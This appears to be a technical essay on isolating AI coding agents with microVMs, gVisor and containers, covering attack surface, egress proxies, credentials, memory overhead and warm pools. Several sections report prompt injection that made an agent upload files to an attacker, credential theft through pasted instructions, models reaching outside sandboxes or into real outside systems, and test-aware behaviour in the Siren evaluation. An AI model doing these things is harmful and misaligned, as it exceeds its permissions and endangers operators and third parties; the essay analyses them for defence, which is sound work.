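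A better test would run a program inside each sandbox that tries to reach as much of the host's code as possible. In a microVM, the program should control the guest's kernel, since a capable attacker would probably take that over first. The test would record every line that ran in the host's kernel, including KVM, and in the VMM or the Sentry. A second run would assume that the VMM or Sentry had been compromised, and let the program make every call that the filter allows. The first run would show how much code the agent could attack to make its first escape, and the second how much of the host's kernel it could reach afterward.

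The comparison would need current versions and recommended settings, including an unprivileged container with a filter suited to its work. It should also weight the code by how often people have found flaws in it, because a thousand lines of well-tested code may be safer than a hundred new ones. Most of the tools already exist, since fuzzers can generate the input and Anjali and colleagues used a standard tool to record which lines ran.

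The researchers could then give the same attacker equal time against each sandbox. The August test in which a model escaped from QEMU but not from Firecracker was a small version of this, but it didn't include gVisor or a well-configured container. If either exposed about as little code as Firecracker and resisted attack for as long, attack surface would no longer be a good reason to give each agent its own virtual machine.

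## Which damage a separate machine limits

An attacker who compromises an agent's environment often doesn't need to break through the hypervisor, because the operator has already given the agent files, credentials or network access worth stealing. The environment's blast radius, which is everything the attacker could read, change or destroy, depends on what the operator passes into it as well as on the boundary around it.

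The table compares what the operator could lose under three ways of running a coding agent. In the first two, the operator mounts the developer's project folder, so the agent works on the real files. In the third, the agent downloads a copy of the project into the guest and works on that. The container has Docker's usual restrictions.

| What happens | Container with the project folder mounted | MicroVM with the project folder mounted | MicroVM with nothing mounted |
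|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes files by mistake | The project and the container's own files | The project and the guest's own files | The guest's own files, including work the agent hasn't yet sent elsewhere |
| Hostile code gains root inside | The project and everything in the container, with more of the host's kernel open to attack | The project and everything in the guest, including controls that the guest enforces | Everything in the guest, including controls that the guest enforces |
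| Hostile code exploits a flaw in the kernel it calls | Possibly the whole host and every container on it | The project and everything in the guest | Everything in the guest |
| The environment holds a cloud credential | Whatever the credential permits | Whatever the credential permits | Whatever the credential permits |
| The agent may contact an approved service | Any data the agent can read and the service will accept | The same | The same, though the agent may have less to read |

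The microVM makes the biggest difference when hostile code exploits a kernel flaw, because the exploited kernel serves only one guest. A flaw in KVM could still expose the host in both microVM columns. Accidental deletion depends more on whether the operator mounted the folder than on whether the agent has its own kernel. The outcome for the credential is the same in all three columns.

A separate machine generally limits harm done through the host's kernel, memory and disk, but not harm done through access that the operator deliberately allows across the boundary.

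### What a mounted folder lets through

If an agent in a microVM deletes result.txt from a mounted project folder, the guest's kernel passes the request to a program on the host, which deletes the real file. The system is working as configured, because the operator gave the agent permission to change that folder. Git normally keeps a project's history in the same folder, so a careless command can delete the history too. The developer then needs a copy stored somewhere else.

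Hostile code can also use a writable folder to reach the host without an escape. It can change a script or settings file in the project, which the developer's own tools may later run outside the guest. In a related problem with Claude Code, Anthropic received three reports between mid-2025 and January 2026 of ways to run code before the user had agreed to trust a project. In the simplest case, Claude Code read a downloaded project's settings at startup, before asking the user whether to trust the project. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer. Those files came from strangers, but an agent with a writable folder could create similar ones.

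Operators can reduce these risks by limiting what the agent may do with the folder. Claude Cowork offers three modes: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. A read-only mount prevents accidental deletion and planted scripts, but the agent can still read the files and might send them elsewhere. The no-delete mode is a compromise for work that has to change files, although an agent could presumably still ruin a file by overwriting it. The program that enforces these limits also has to follow links before checking a path, because a link inside an approved folder can point to a file outside it.

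Another option is to give the agent a copy of the project and review its changes before they reach the original. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system that does this with Firecracker. The system copies the project into the guest but leaves out files that usually hold credentials, such as SSH keys. When the job ends, the agent's changes come back as a patch, a list of edits to each file. A program on the host accepts or rejects the changes to every file before it writes any of them, and changes to sensitive files need explicit consent. If the agent deletes half the project, the original stays intact until someone applies the patch. A harmful edit can still pass review if it looks like ordinary code.

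The table holds only if the boundary around the guest works. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that Cowork's guest could see only the folder the user had selected and Claude's own settings folder. Two months later, security researchers demonstrated an attack that, despite the virtual machine, could read and change files anywhere on a Mac and obtain login credentials for online services. *Claude Cowork escaped sandbox on Mac, had full access to all files* (Lovejoy, 2026) reports that it exposed the sessions of around half a million Mac users, some of whom were still vulnerable at the time. *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Anthropic had only partially mitigated the problem.

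Anthropic has since introduced a version of Cowork that runs the virtual machine in the cloud. In *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026), an Anthropic employee says that each session gets its own sandbox and that the desktop app fetches files when the virtual machine needs them. Code that escaped this machine would reach Anthropic's infrastructure instead of the user's computer. The safety of the user's files would then depend mainly on how well the desktop app checks each request.

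### Root access inside the guest

Gaining root may give an attacker little extra access in a microVM that serves one agent, though it is serious on an ordinary server. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service for hosting agents, gives each user session its own microVM. According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, the service's persistent file systems record file permissions but don't enforce them within a session, because the agent is the microVM's only user. Hostile code in the session can therefore read the agent's stored files without becoming root.

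Root access matters more when the operator relies on controls inside the guest. Suppose an agent may contact only two addresses. Code with root access can delete that rule if the guest's kernel enforces it, but if a program on the host enforces it, the code must escape the guest before it can change the rule. Code with root access can also alter logs that exist only in the guest, but not copies already on another machine.

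Cowork uses two controls outside the guest's kernel and four inside it. Only the two outside would survive an attacker with root access, but the other four still help against mistakes and less capable attacks. AWS likewise recommends running an agent's container as an ordinary user even inside a microVM, to limit what an attacker could do after exploiting a flaw in the agent's software.

### How files left through an approved address

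Cowork's virtual machine could contact only addresses on an approved list. The list included Anthropic's servers, which Cowork needs to work. An outside report showed that an attacker could use this permission to steal files. The attack started with a malicious file in the folder the user had shared with Cowork. Claude followed hidden instructions in the file and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account on Anthropic's servers.

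The network proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. Anthropic writes that "the sandbox worked perfectly" but the data still left. The attack didn't need a flaw in the guest's kernel, the hypervisor or the host, so a stronger virtual machine would have made no difference.

Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's servers and passes only requests carrying the token issued to that machine for that session. A request with an attacker's key now fails, even though it goes to an approved address. The proxy also blocks a feature that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

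Anthropic put the proxy in the guest because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program. But hostile code with root access might change or bypass a proxy in the same guest. Unless something outside the guest enforces the same rule, the proxy protects better against a misled agent than against code that controls the whole guest. A proxy on the user's computer but outside the guest could also identify where the traffic came from, and root access in the guest wouldn't be enough to alter the proxy.

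After the incident, Anthropic stopped treating its list of approved addresses as a filter on destinations and began treating each entry as permission to use every function available at that address. A trustworthy service can still carry data to a stranger if it lets people upload files, post messages or create accounts.

In Anthropic's other main case, a test in February 2026, one of its researchers persuaded an employee to paste what looked like routine instructions into Claude Code. The instructions included a step that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude completed it in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's defences check for actions that conflict with the user's wishes, but here the user had entered the instructions. Keeping the credentials file out of the agent's environment would have prevented the theft, whether that environment was a microVM or a container.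 So would a network rule that blocked the outside address.

### Agents that reach outside without an attacker

An agent may also use something outside its sandbox simply because it would help with the task. Anthropic reports that its models have occasionally escaped a sandbox for this reason. More capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to block.

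Newer models seem to reach outside their sandboxes less often. In Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, the model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

These figures probably come from Siren, a test that O'Rahilly and Kaviani built at Anthropic and describe in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (2026). Siren gives a model a routine task in a flawed sandbox and places something useful outside, such as a credential. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios and 26 flawed environments, which include containers, gVisor and virtual machines. Some tasks stress urgency or ask the model to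 search widely, but none gives permission to leave the sandbox. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds each environment to protect real systems.

The results depend heavily on what counts as a failure. The newest models reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used what they found without reasonable justification in only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. The low rate of unjustified use is somewhat reassuring about misuse, but the rate of reaching outside matters more to an operator who needs the agent to stay inside its sandbox.

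Attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96% when Anthropic described the sandbox and its limits in the model's instructions and told the model to stop and report if it lacked access. Anthropic then added a tool for reporting security flaws and an automatic check on each command. With all three measures, five models had no unjustified uses and Mythos 5 had 0.1%.

These percentages don't measure behaviour in ordinary work, because Anthropic chose tempting scenarios and ran the models without its products' usual safeguards. The models may also have behaved better because they suspected a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in a separate set of audits, awareness of being tested shaped a meaningful choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about the effect's size or direction.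 The improvement from 39% to 3.1% is encouraging, but it doesn't justify leaving a known hole in a sandbox. Anthropic likewise says that its measures don't replace correct configuration and security fixes.

### Network rules outside the guest

Egress control, which limits the destinations an environment may contact, can prevent some damage that a separate kernel cannot, including harm to people who have no connection with the operator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Isolating the models perfectly from their host would not have protected those organisations.

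Tracekit Box enforces its network rules on the host. Its microVM has no network card, so all traffic has to pass through a local channel to a proxy outside the guest. For each connection:

1. Code in the guest asks the proxy to connect to a named host.
2. If the name is on the approved list, the proxy looks up its address. It refuses addresses on private networks and the address from which cloud machines obtain credentials, even if the operator has put them on the list.
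3. A separate program on the host, which the agent can't contact, decides whether to allow the connection and records the decision.
4. If the name isn't on the approved list, the connection also waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. Nothing in the guest can give that approval.

A guest without a network card also can't use kinds of traffic that a filter fails to cover. Ghosh cites a case OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a research agent reached an outside chatbot through such a gap in filtering.

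These rules have the same weakness as Cowork's list. Ghosh acknowledges that Tracekit Box doesn't check what the agent sends to an approved host, and that some approved services can pass data on to others. An operator therefore has to consider what someone could do with a service before approving it. A package registry that only allows downloads is safer to approve than a general file-storage service, although even a download request can carry a little information out.

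Tracekit Box is also an early version. Its 13 main tests pass, but it doesn't yet use the jailer that Firecracker's developers recommend, so an attacker who took over the VMM would face one fewer barrier. Its network controls are still a useful design for other products to copy.

### Credentials the agent can use but not read

The potential damage from a cloud credential is the same in all three columns of the table because the credential gives access to systems outside the machine. If it permits the agent to delete a company's database, the agent can do so even from a perfectly isolated microVM. Destroying the microVM won't restore the database, and a thief who copied the credential may be able to use it from another computer.

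In AgentCore, for example, an operator gives the agent a role, which is a set of permissions in the operator's AWS account, and AWS warns that any code in the microVM can obtain the role's credentials. That includes a malicious package or a script the agent wrote by mistake. AWS advises operators to limit the role to what the agent needs. The policies its setup tool generates are too broad for this and suit only development and testing. The role should also have no more permissions than the people who can start the agent, or they could use the agent to do things their own accounts don't permit.

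A stolen credential is less useful if it expires quickly. A thief can use a 15-minute token for at most 15 minutes, but can use a key that the operator replaces every 90 days for up to 90 days. A short lifetime does little against hostile code still running in the guest if that code can request a new token whenever the old one expires, so the operator also needs a way to stop it from getting new tokens. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the host computer's password store, and the virtual machine gets a token with narrower permissions for one session. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's login.

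Some systems never give the guest the real credential. An agent in Tracekit Box sees only a placeholder. The proxy on the host machine replaces it with the real value in one part of a request, and only for the exact destination hosts that the operator has chosen. If the service repeats the credential in its reply, the proxy removes it before the agent can read it.

Keeping credentials in a proxy prevents an agent from stealing them but not from misusing them. An agent that can't read a code-hosting token may still be able to use it through the proxy, and can then delete a repository if the token permits deletion. The operator therefore still has to limit the token's permissions.

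### The right machine for the right user

A hosted agent service can isolate every machine correctly and still connect a user to the wrong one. AgentCore identifies each microVM by a session ID, but it doesn't enforce which user a session belongs to. AWS leaves that to the customer's application, which must keep its own record of users and sessions.

Suppose a tax company's website uses AgentCore, and Alice's agent is working on her tax return in session A. When Bob opens the website, a bug in the company's code attaches session A to his request. The request is valid and comes from the company's application, so AgentCore passes it to Alice's microVM. Bob can now ask the agent about Alice's documents, even though no microVM has accessed another's memory or disk. A container service with the same design would fail in the same way.

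The company can prevent this by looking up the session on its own server after it verifies Bob's login, instead of accepting a session ID from his browser. AWS gives similar advice about user IDs. One of its methods for getting access to other services on a user's behalf accepts the user ID as plain text without verifying it. An application that copies the ID from the browser's request could let one customer impersonate another. For production use, AWS prefers a signed login token, whose origin and expiry date it can check.

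### What security software can no longer see

The boundary that protects the host from an agent also hides the agent from the host's security software. Cowork's local virtual machine appeared to that software as a single hypervisor process whose contents it couldn't inspect. Anthropic offers event logs instead, but they can't stop an attack in progress. This may be a serious obstacle for a company whose security rules require it to monitor every computer.

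An operator could install monitoring software in the guest, but code with root access might disable it. Records made outside the guest are harder to tamper with, though they contain less detail. Tracekit Box signs a record of every command the host starts in the guest, every connection, and every file it writes back to the project. It doesn't record each process that a command starts. AgentCore similarly logs the commands an application sends through its command service.

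If the harness keeps a transcript of the model's actions, that provides another record, though searching transcripts is slow and can miss incidents. After the incidents in its security tests, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It later found a fourth in a set of tests it had overlooked, which also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet use and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found no further cases as serious as the first four.

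A theft like the one in Cowork may go unnoticed even in a complete log, because it appears only as a successful request that the agent had permission to make. Anthropic therefore recommends checking web pages and tool results for malicious instructions before the model reads them, although this slows the agent and misses some attacks.

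## What a separate machine per agent costs

MicroVMs usually involve a tradeoff in memory, though very little in startup time, despite Docker's claim that they involve none. An extra second at startup matters little to an agent that works for several minutes. But a microVM tends to keep memory allocated after its agent has finished using it, and memory often limits how many agents fit on a server.

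### From 125 milliseconds to a working agent

In 2020, Agache and colleagues reported that Firecracker could start a guest's application code in under 125 milliseconds, added less than 5 megabytes of memory per machine, and could create up to 150 machines per second on one host.

The boot tests used favourable conditions. Timing stopped when the guest's kernel started its first program, which only signalled that it was running. The guest had a stripped-down kernel and no network connection. A network card added about 20 milliseconds to the boot time, and Ubuntu's standard kernel added about 900.

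*Nanvix* (2026) measured how long a small web server took to send its first reply, including the time to set up its network devices and start the program.

| | Plain process | gVisor | Firecracker | Firecracker from a snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to first reply | 3 ms | 161 ms | 1,055 ms | 69 ms |
| 99% of first replies arrived within | 19 ms | 1,186 ms | 1,098 ms | 84 ms |
| Median reply once running | 0.12 ms | 0.39 ms | 0.24 ms | Not reported |
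| New sandboxes per second, replaying real cloud traffic | 4,310 | 9 | 43 | 43 |

Firecracker's startup time was more than eight times its 2020 figure. A fuller guest kernel may explain part of the difference. Once running, though, Firecracker responded faster than gVisor, and the server could start more Firecracker machines per second than gVisor sandboxes.

*Nanvix* presents a rival design and didn't test an ordinary container. Results also vary widely between test setups. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which evaluates virtual machines from the company Edera, measured gVisor's startup at 444 to 684 milliseconds, depending on the underlying system, so operators should measure startup on their own servers.

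Loading the agent's software can take much longer than booting the machine. In *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026), a container with three large Python packages in its image took 17.4 seconds to become ready when the server had no copy of that image, mostly because the packages had to be downloaded and unpacked. Loading a single package from a local disk took 1.0 to 2.8 seconds, even with its code already compiled. Restoring a saved copy of memory with the package loaded took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds, though such copies can also preserve secrets.

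In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured 144 coding tasks run in containers and found a median duration of 8.1 minutes. One extra second of boot time would lengthen the median task by about 0.2%. Preparing the container and starting the agent already took 31% to 48% of the total time, mainly because the container software had to adjust file ownership across very large images. Boot time matters more when a user is waiting for a short calculation or an operator creates a new machine for every command.

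### Where a microVM's memory goes

Firecracker's figure of 5 megabytes covers only the virtual machine monitor (VMM). The guest's kernel, files and programs need additional memory. In the 2020 tests, the Firecracker VMM used about 3 megabytes, Cloud Hypervisor 13 and QEMU 131, almost regardless of guest size.

Part of the guest kernel's memory overhead grows with the machine's memory. Linux normally keeps a 64-byte record for each 4-kilobyte page, so these records take up 1/64 of the memory it manages. In a guest with 4 gigabytes, the records alone occupy 64 megabytes, more than ten times the VMM's overhead.

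*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two further ways that microVMs waste memory. When a guest reads a file from its virtual disk, the host and the guest may both cache the data. When a program in the guest exits, the guest's kernel marks the program's memory as free but doesn't automatically return it to the host. A container avoids both problems because its files and processes use the host's memory management.

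DeepSeek uses this system to train and test its agents. It has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one server without trouble. Huang and colleagues call these numbers demonstrated operating points, not limits. Each server has about 1.5 terabytes of memory, or roughly half a gigabyte per container and two gigabytes per microVM. The comparison isn't exact, since DeepSeek uses the two for different tasks and runs its containers inside larger virtual machines. Still, a fourfold difference in production is good evidence that microVMs need noticeably more server resources than containers.

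DeepSeek has reduced the waste in two ways. The first lets microVMs share a single cached copy of their common files, which cut peak memory by 40.2% in one test. Shared files can leak information through timing, so an operator with several tenants may have to limit sharing to machines that belong to the same tenant. The second method finds file data that a guest hasn't used recently, frees it and reports the free pages to the host. This reduced memory use over time by 21.2% but left the peak almost unchanged.

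### Why agents are an awkward load

A coding agent alternates between waiting for the model and running tools. Zheng and colleagues found that an agent's harness and supporting software used about 185 megabytes of memory when little else was running. A tool such as a test suite could raise the total to between 500 megabytes and 2 gigabytes, and sometimes to 4 gigabytes, often for only a second or two. In the most extreme task, peak memory was 15.4 times the average.

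Average processor use was only 8% to 13% of one core, so a server would usually run out of memory long before it ran out of processor time. If an operator reserved 2 to 4 gigabytes for every agent, a server with 128 gigabytes could hold 32 to 64 agents.

Most operators would rather overcommit, which means promising the agents more memory in total than the server has and relying on them not to need it all at once. This requires the host to recover memory between bursts, and a microVM makes that difficult. From outside the guest, two very different kinds of page can look the same:

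- An idle page belongs to a program that is waiting. The harness's record of the conversation is an example, and the harness will need it when the model replies.
- A dead page belonged to a program that has exited. Nothing will read its contents again.

The host should move idle pages, which the harness still needs, to disk and discard dead pages, which nothing needs. But it can tell only which pages the guest has used recently, so it can't distinguish the two. Moving both to disk wastes time saving dead pages, and discarding both destroys the harness's data.

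A guest can report its free pages to the host, as DeepSeek's do, but usually only in blocks of 2 megabytes, so one small piece of live data can keep a whole block in use. Hosts prefer these large blocks because they speed up address translation. In *ParaCell*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2026) recorded Claude Code's memory use during programming tasks and found that allocating memory in 2-megabyte blocks wasted 23.3% on average compared with 4-kilobyte pages.

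### How a balloon can starve a guest

Ballooning is an older way to take memory back from a guest. The guest runs a driver called a balloon, which the host inflates when it needs memory. The driver then requests pages from the guest's kernel, as an ordinary program would, and reports to the host which ones it received. The host can give the physical memory behind those pages to another machine. When the balloon deflates, the guest can use the pages again.

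Ballooning works if the host can predict how much memory the guest will need, which it usually can't with an agent. A balloon sized for a waiting harness may leave too little memory for the next tool, and the host can't detect the shortage until the tool is already running. The guest's kernel then has to search for pages to free, which slows the tool or causes it to fail.

A customer of the hosting company Fly.io described a severe case in *Virtio-balloon overcommit causing severe memory thrashing on 8-CPU / 8GB Firecracker VMs*. The memory balloon took about 6.5 of the machine's 8 gigabytes, leaving 1.4 gigabytes for software that regularly used about 2. The guest kept discarding file data and reading it back from disk, about 2 terabytes in two hours, and requests took 30 to 100 seconds. A similar machine with about half a gigabyte more memory stayed healthy.

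The customer also found that the balloon wasn't set to deflate when the guest ran short of memory. Fly.io's staff replied that they were testing the feature on some hosts and would use the report to adjust it. This is one customer's diagnosis, but it shows how little spare memory a guest can have.

### How Tide separates idle memory from dead memory

The harness starts each wait and each tool, so it has the information that the host lacks. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, September 2026) describes a system that passes this information to the host. The system divides much of the guest's memory into separate regions. The harness gets one, and most tools each get a new one. Each region consists of whole 2-megabyte blocks, so the host can take back one region without disturbing another.

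A small program called Anchor runs in the guest, outside these regions, and manages them:

1. Anchor starts the harness in its own region. From then on, the harness sends its model requests and tool calls through Anchor.
2. When the harness is waiting for the model, Anchor allows a short grace period in case the reply comes quickly. It then pauses the harness and asks the host to move the harness's region to disk. If the harness runs several agents, Anchor does this only when all of them are waiting.
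3. As the model finishes reasoning, Anchor asks the host to bring back the pages the harness will need next. The harness resumes when the reply arrives.
4. If the model requests a tool, Anchor creates a new region and starts the tool there. Any processes the tool starts use the same region. Quick commands, such as listing a directory, skip this step. During a long tool call, Anchor can move the harness's region to disk again.
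5. When the tool and all its processes have exited, Anchor keeps their output and tells the host to discard the region. The host writes none of it to disk.

Unlike a balloon, Tide never lowers the guest's memory limit, so the next tool can use as much memory as the machine allows.

Wu and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs on six tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, using Firecracker with and without Tide. The version without Tide already reported free pages to the host.

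| Harness | Host memory used over the whole run | Harness time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 45.3% less | 5.1% more |
| OpenClaude | 41.0% less | 1.1% more |
| Codex | 34.2% less | 1.9% more |

The extra time came from reading pages back from disk. The savings are large for such a small delay, but the percentages exclude the memory each machine already held at the start of the replay. The saving for a whole machine would therefore be smaller. The researchers replayed only one run of each task with each harness. The tools in these tasks used little memory, so most of the saving probably came from moving the idle harness to disk. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well Tide handles the multi-gigabyte bursts that make agents hard to host.

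Tide also adds code to Firecracker to handle requests from the guest, which slightly enlarges the attack surface. The requests refer only to the guest's own memory, so a false one should mainly harm the guest that sent it.

### How many agents fit in 256 gigabytes

Suppose an operator has a server with 256 gigabytes of memory and sets aside 16 for the host, leaving 240 for agents. The harness takes 200 megabytes, close to what Zheng and colleagues measured. Each tool needs 2 gigabytes at its peak, and the operator expects at most 5% of agents to reach that peak at once. The operator therefore reserves 5% of 2,000 megabytes, or 100 megabytes, per agent for these bursts.

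The estimate for a plain microVM adds 100 megabytes for the VMM and the guest's kernel, and 400 megabytes for duplicate file data and freed memory that the host hasn't recovered. The estimate with reclamation applies Tide's middle result, a saving of 41% on everything except the VMM, the kernel and the reserve.

| Megabytes per agent | Container | Plain microVM | MicroVM with reclamation |
|---|---|---|---|
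| VMM and guest kernel | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Harness and unrecovered memory | 200 | 600 | 354 |
| Share of the reserve for bursts | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 300 | 800 | 554 |
| Agents on the server | 800 | 300 | 433 |

In this example, a plain microVM uses about 2.7 times as much memory as a container, and one with reclamation uses about 1.8 times as much. The 400 megabytes for duplicate and unrecovered memory is the least certain assumption and affects the result most. At 100 megabytes, the server would hold 480 plain microVMs, and at 800 it would hold 200. Removing Firecracker's own 5 megabytes would make room for only one more.

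The gap nearly disappears if the operator reserves every agent's full peak. A container would then need 2,200 megabytes and a microVM about 2,300, so the server would hold 109 containers or 104 microVMs. The claim that microVMs cost nearly the same as containers is therefore reasonable if operators reserve memory this way, but wrong if they overcommit it to save money.

Overcommitting is risky under either design because some tools will slow down or fail if more agents than expected run large tools at once. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a system that limits how many agents can run and how quickly their memory can grow. In one test with 8 gigabytes of memory, the system had no out-of-memory failures with both limits in place and three without the limit on memory growth.

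*TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Tide, proposes briefly holding back the model's reply until the server has room to run the next tool. The agent waits a little longer, but the tool then runs at its normal speed. This is especially useful for an agent trying to speed up a program, because competition from other agents would distort its measurements.

The example also assumes a physical server. On a rented virtual machine, nested virtualization adds further delays. Wu, Gu and colleagues cite earlier research in which it more than doubled container startup time.

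### The temptation to share a machine

Sandboxes become a larger part of the bill as models get cheaper. Li and colleagues ran three OpenAI models on the same tasks and found that processors and memory for the sandboxes made up 16% of the total cost with GPT-6 Sol but 74% with the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna. Operators can reduce that cost by putting several agents in one virtual machine, so that they share a kernel and a file cache.

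AWS began offering this arrangement in August 2026, when it added runtime instances to AgentCore. InfoQ's *Multi Agent Collaboration Gets Persistent Compute in Bedrock AgentCore* reports that sessions on these rented machines can last 14 days, compared with 8 hours in AgentCore's microVMs. The machines can also use GPUs, and several agents can work in one shared directory. AWS presents them as an addition to its microVMs. A team whose agents write and test the same program may have good reasons besides cost to choose them.

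The pricing also encourages operators to run several agents on one machine. AgentCore charges for its microVMs by the processor time an agent uses and its peak memory, while a runtime instance costs the same whether its agents are busy or waiting. A cost analysis cited by InfoQ estimates that an instance becomes cheaper at about 24% sustained processor use, and recommends placing several agents on each one. Agents like those Zheng and colleagues measured use 8% to 13% of a core, so an operator would need roughly two to four of them per core to reach that level.

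AWS warns that agents on the same instance aren't isolated from each other, whether they run in containers or as ordinary processes, and must all trust one another. An attacker who hijacks one agent may therefore be able to change files that another agent will use, or reach that agent's credentials, without exploiting a kernel flaw.

Operators can also save money by reusing a machine instead of sharing it. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, AgentCore destroys each microVM and clears its memory when its session ends. An operator who keeps the machine running for the next task avoids starting a new one, but the next agent may be able to read what the previous one left behind.

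## Warm pools and the memory a previous agent leaves behind

A warm pool is a set of environments that an operator starts in advance, or keeps running after use, so that new tasks don't have to wait. Operators run these pools in three ways, which differ in whose data an agent might find.

In a single-use pool, the operator boots machines before anyone needs them, gives each to one agent and then destroys it. Lambda uses a pool like this. Agache and colleagues explain that a program on each server keeps a few microVMs booted because even a 125-millisecond boot is too slow when a customer's request is waiting. No earlier agent has used the machine, so data could pass from one agent to another only through the host's memory or disks.

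In a same-owner pool, a machine stays on after a task and takes the owner's next one. Any leftover data stays with that owner, which is often harmless and sometimes useful. But a company's payroll agent may leave salary data where its web research agent can read it. A hijacked agent may also alter an installed package that the next agent on that machine will run.

In a recycling pool, the operator cleans a used machine and gives it to a different tenant. Anything the cleaning misses leaks from one tenant to the next, so this kind of pool needs the most thorough cleaning.

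### Six places where data can remain

Suppose an agent has read a file of salaries, queried the company's database and written a report. The table shows where traces of that work could remain.

| Where data remains | What clears it | Who has to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Processes and files in a reused guest | Ending the machine, or stopping every process and discarding the writable disk layer | The operator, or the customer's own code if the service reuses machines for that customer |
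| Memory the guest's kernel has freed | Ending the machine, or a guest kernel that zeroes freed pages | Whoever supplies the guest's kernel |
| Physical memory the host gives to the next machine | Zeroing each page before reuse | The host's kernel or hypervisor |
| Swap space on the host's disk | Turning swap off, or encrypting it | The host's operator |
| Disk blocks the host gives to the next machine | Zeroing the blocks, or destroying their encryption key | The host's storage software |
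| Open connections to other services | Ending the machine, or closing each connection, and revoking any login that outlasts it | The operator, and the service at the other end |

Freed memory and deleted files can expose a previous agent's data to another agent only if both use the same guest. The guest's kernel normally leaves the contents of freed memory in place. An ordinary program can't read them, because Linux fills a page with zeros before giving it to a program, but code that controls the guest's kernel can. Deleting a file frees its sectors, but code with root access can often read the old contents from the virtual disk until something overwrites them.

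Cleaning a guest from the inside also fails if an attacker has taken over its kernel, because the cleaning program depends on that kernel to stop processes and delete files. Destroying the microVM removes the compromised kernel along with everything else in the guest's memory.

An open connection can expose more than a leftover file can. If an agent leaves a database connection open and logged in as Alice, the next agent may be able to run queries with Alice's permissions. Shutting down the machine closes its side of the connection but doesn't revoke a login token that the agent copied elsewhere.

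### How the host clears memory

When a microVM ends, the host's kernel takes back its physical memory. A page that held part of the salary file may soon belong to another guest. The host has to erase the page first, because the hypervisor's page tables would correctly give the new guest access to it and so can't protect the old contents.

Standard Linux already does most of the work of clearing memory between agents. A guest's memory usually belongs to its virtual machine monitor (VMM), which is an ordinary process, so the host's kernel zeroes each page before a new VMM can use it. Until then, the previous agent's data, such as salaries, may remain in free memory, where an attacker who found a flaw in the host's kernel could read it.

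Ghaf, an open-source operating system that runs its parts in separate microVMs, removes that delay. *VM Memory Zeroing and Wipe on Shutdown* describes a host kernel that wipes pages when a machine releases them and zeroes them again before reallocating them. Ghaf's developers build both settings into the kernel and describe the slowdown as modest, without giving a figure. If a processor core can zero 10 gigabytes a second, clearing a 512-megabyte machine takes about 50 milliseconds, and the host can do much of it after the agent has finished.

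The host has to wipe the memory because a guest may be hostile or may crash before it can clean up. The host also has to do this whenever memory is reassigned, not only when a machine ends, because ballooning, free-page reporting and Tide all return memory from a running guest, and those pages can hold secrets too.

### Swap and reused disk blocks

Swap can leave an agent's memory on disk long after the agent has gone. Agache and colleagues report that AWS turns swap off for Lambda and Fargate, but Firecracker's host guide also allows secure swap. One way to secure it is to encrypt it with a random key that the host creates at startup and never saves, so nobody can read the old contents after a restart.

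This advice conflicts with some of the memory savings described earlier. Tide, for example, moves an idle harness to disk, and the harness's conversation history may include passwords or customer records. An operator who uses such a system on a server with several tenants should encrypt that storage and discard its contents when the agent finishes.

If a microVM's writable layer is an ordinary file on the host, deleting that file is enough to keep its data from the next guest. The host's file system returns zeros for unwritten parts of a new file, so the next guest can't read the old blocks. Raw disk volumes may not have this protection.

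AWS encrypts each volume on EC2's newer local drives with a separate key that exists only in a hardware module. It destroys the key when the customer stops or terminates the machine. AWS also resets every block. Destroying the key is quick even for a very large disk, and any block that the reset missed becomes unreadable.

Text that an agent prints can also end up in the host's logs. Firecracker's guide advises against enabling the guest's serial port in production, mainly because a guest could fill the host's storage with output. Disabling the port from outside the guest would also remove this small source of leftover data.

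### AgentCore's rule of one machine per session

AgentCore never gives one session's microVM to another session. Between requests, the microVM stays on with the conversation and files intact. By default, AWS ends it after 15 idle minutes or 8 hours in total, whichever comes first. An agent that works in the background has to report that it is busy, or the service may count it as idle.

The session ID remains valid after its microVM is gone. If Alice comes back at 10:00, AWS starts a new microVM under the same ID, without the old memory or temporary files. The customer can also configure session storage, a directory that AWS keeps from one microVM to the next. This helps an agent continue its work, but it also preserves any malicious script saved there from an earlier microVM.

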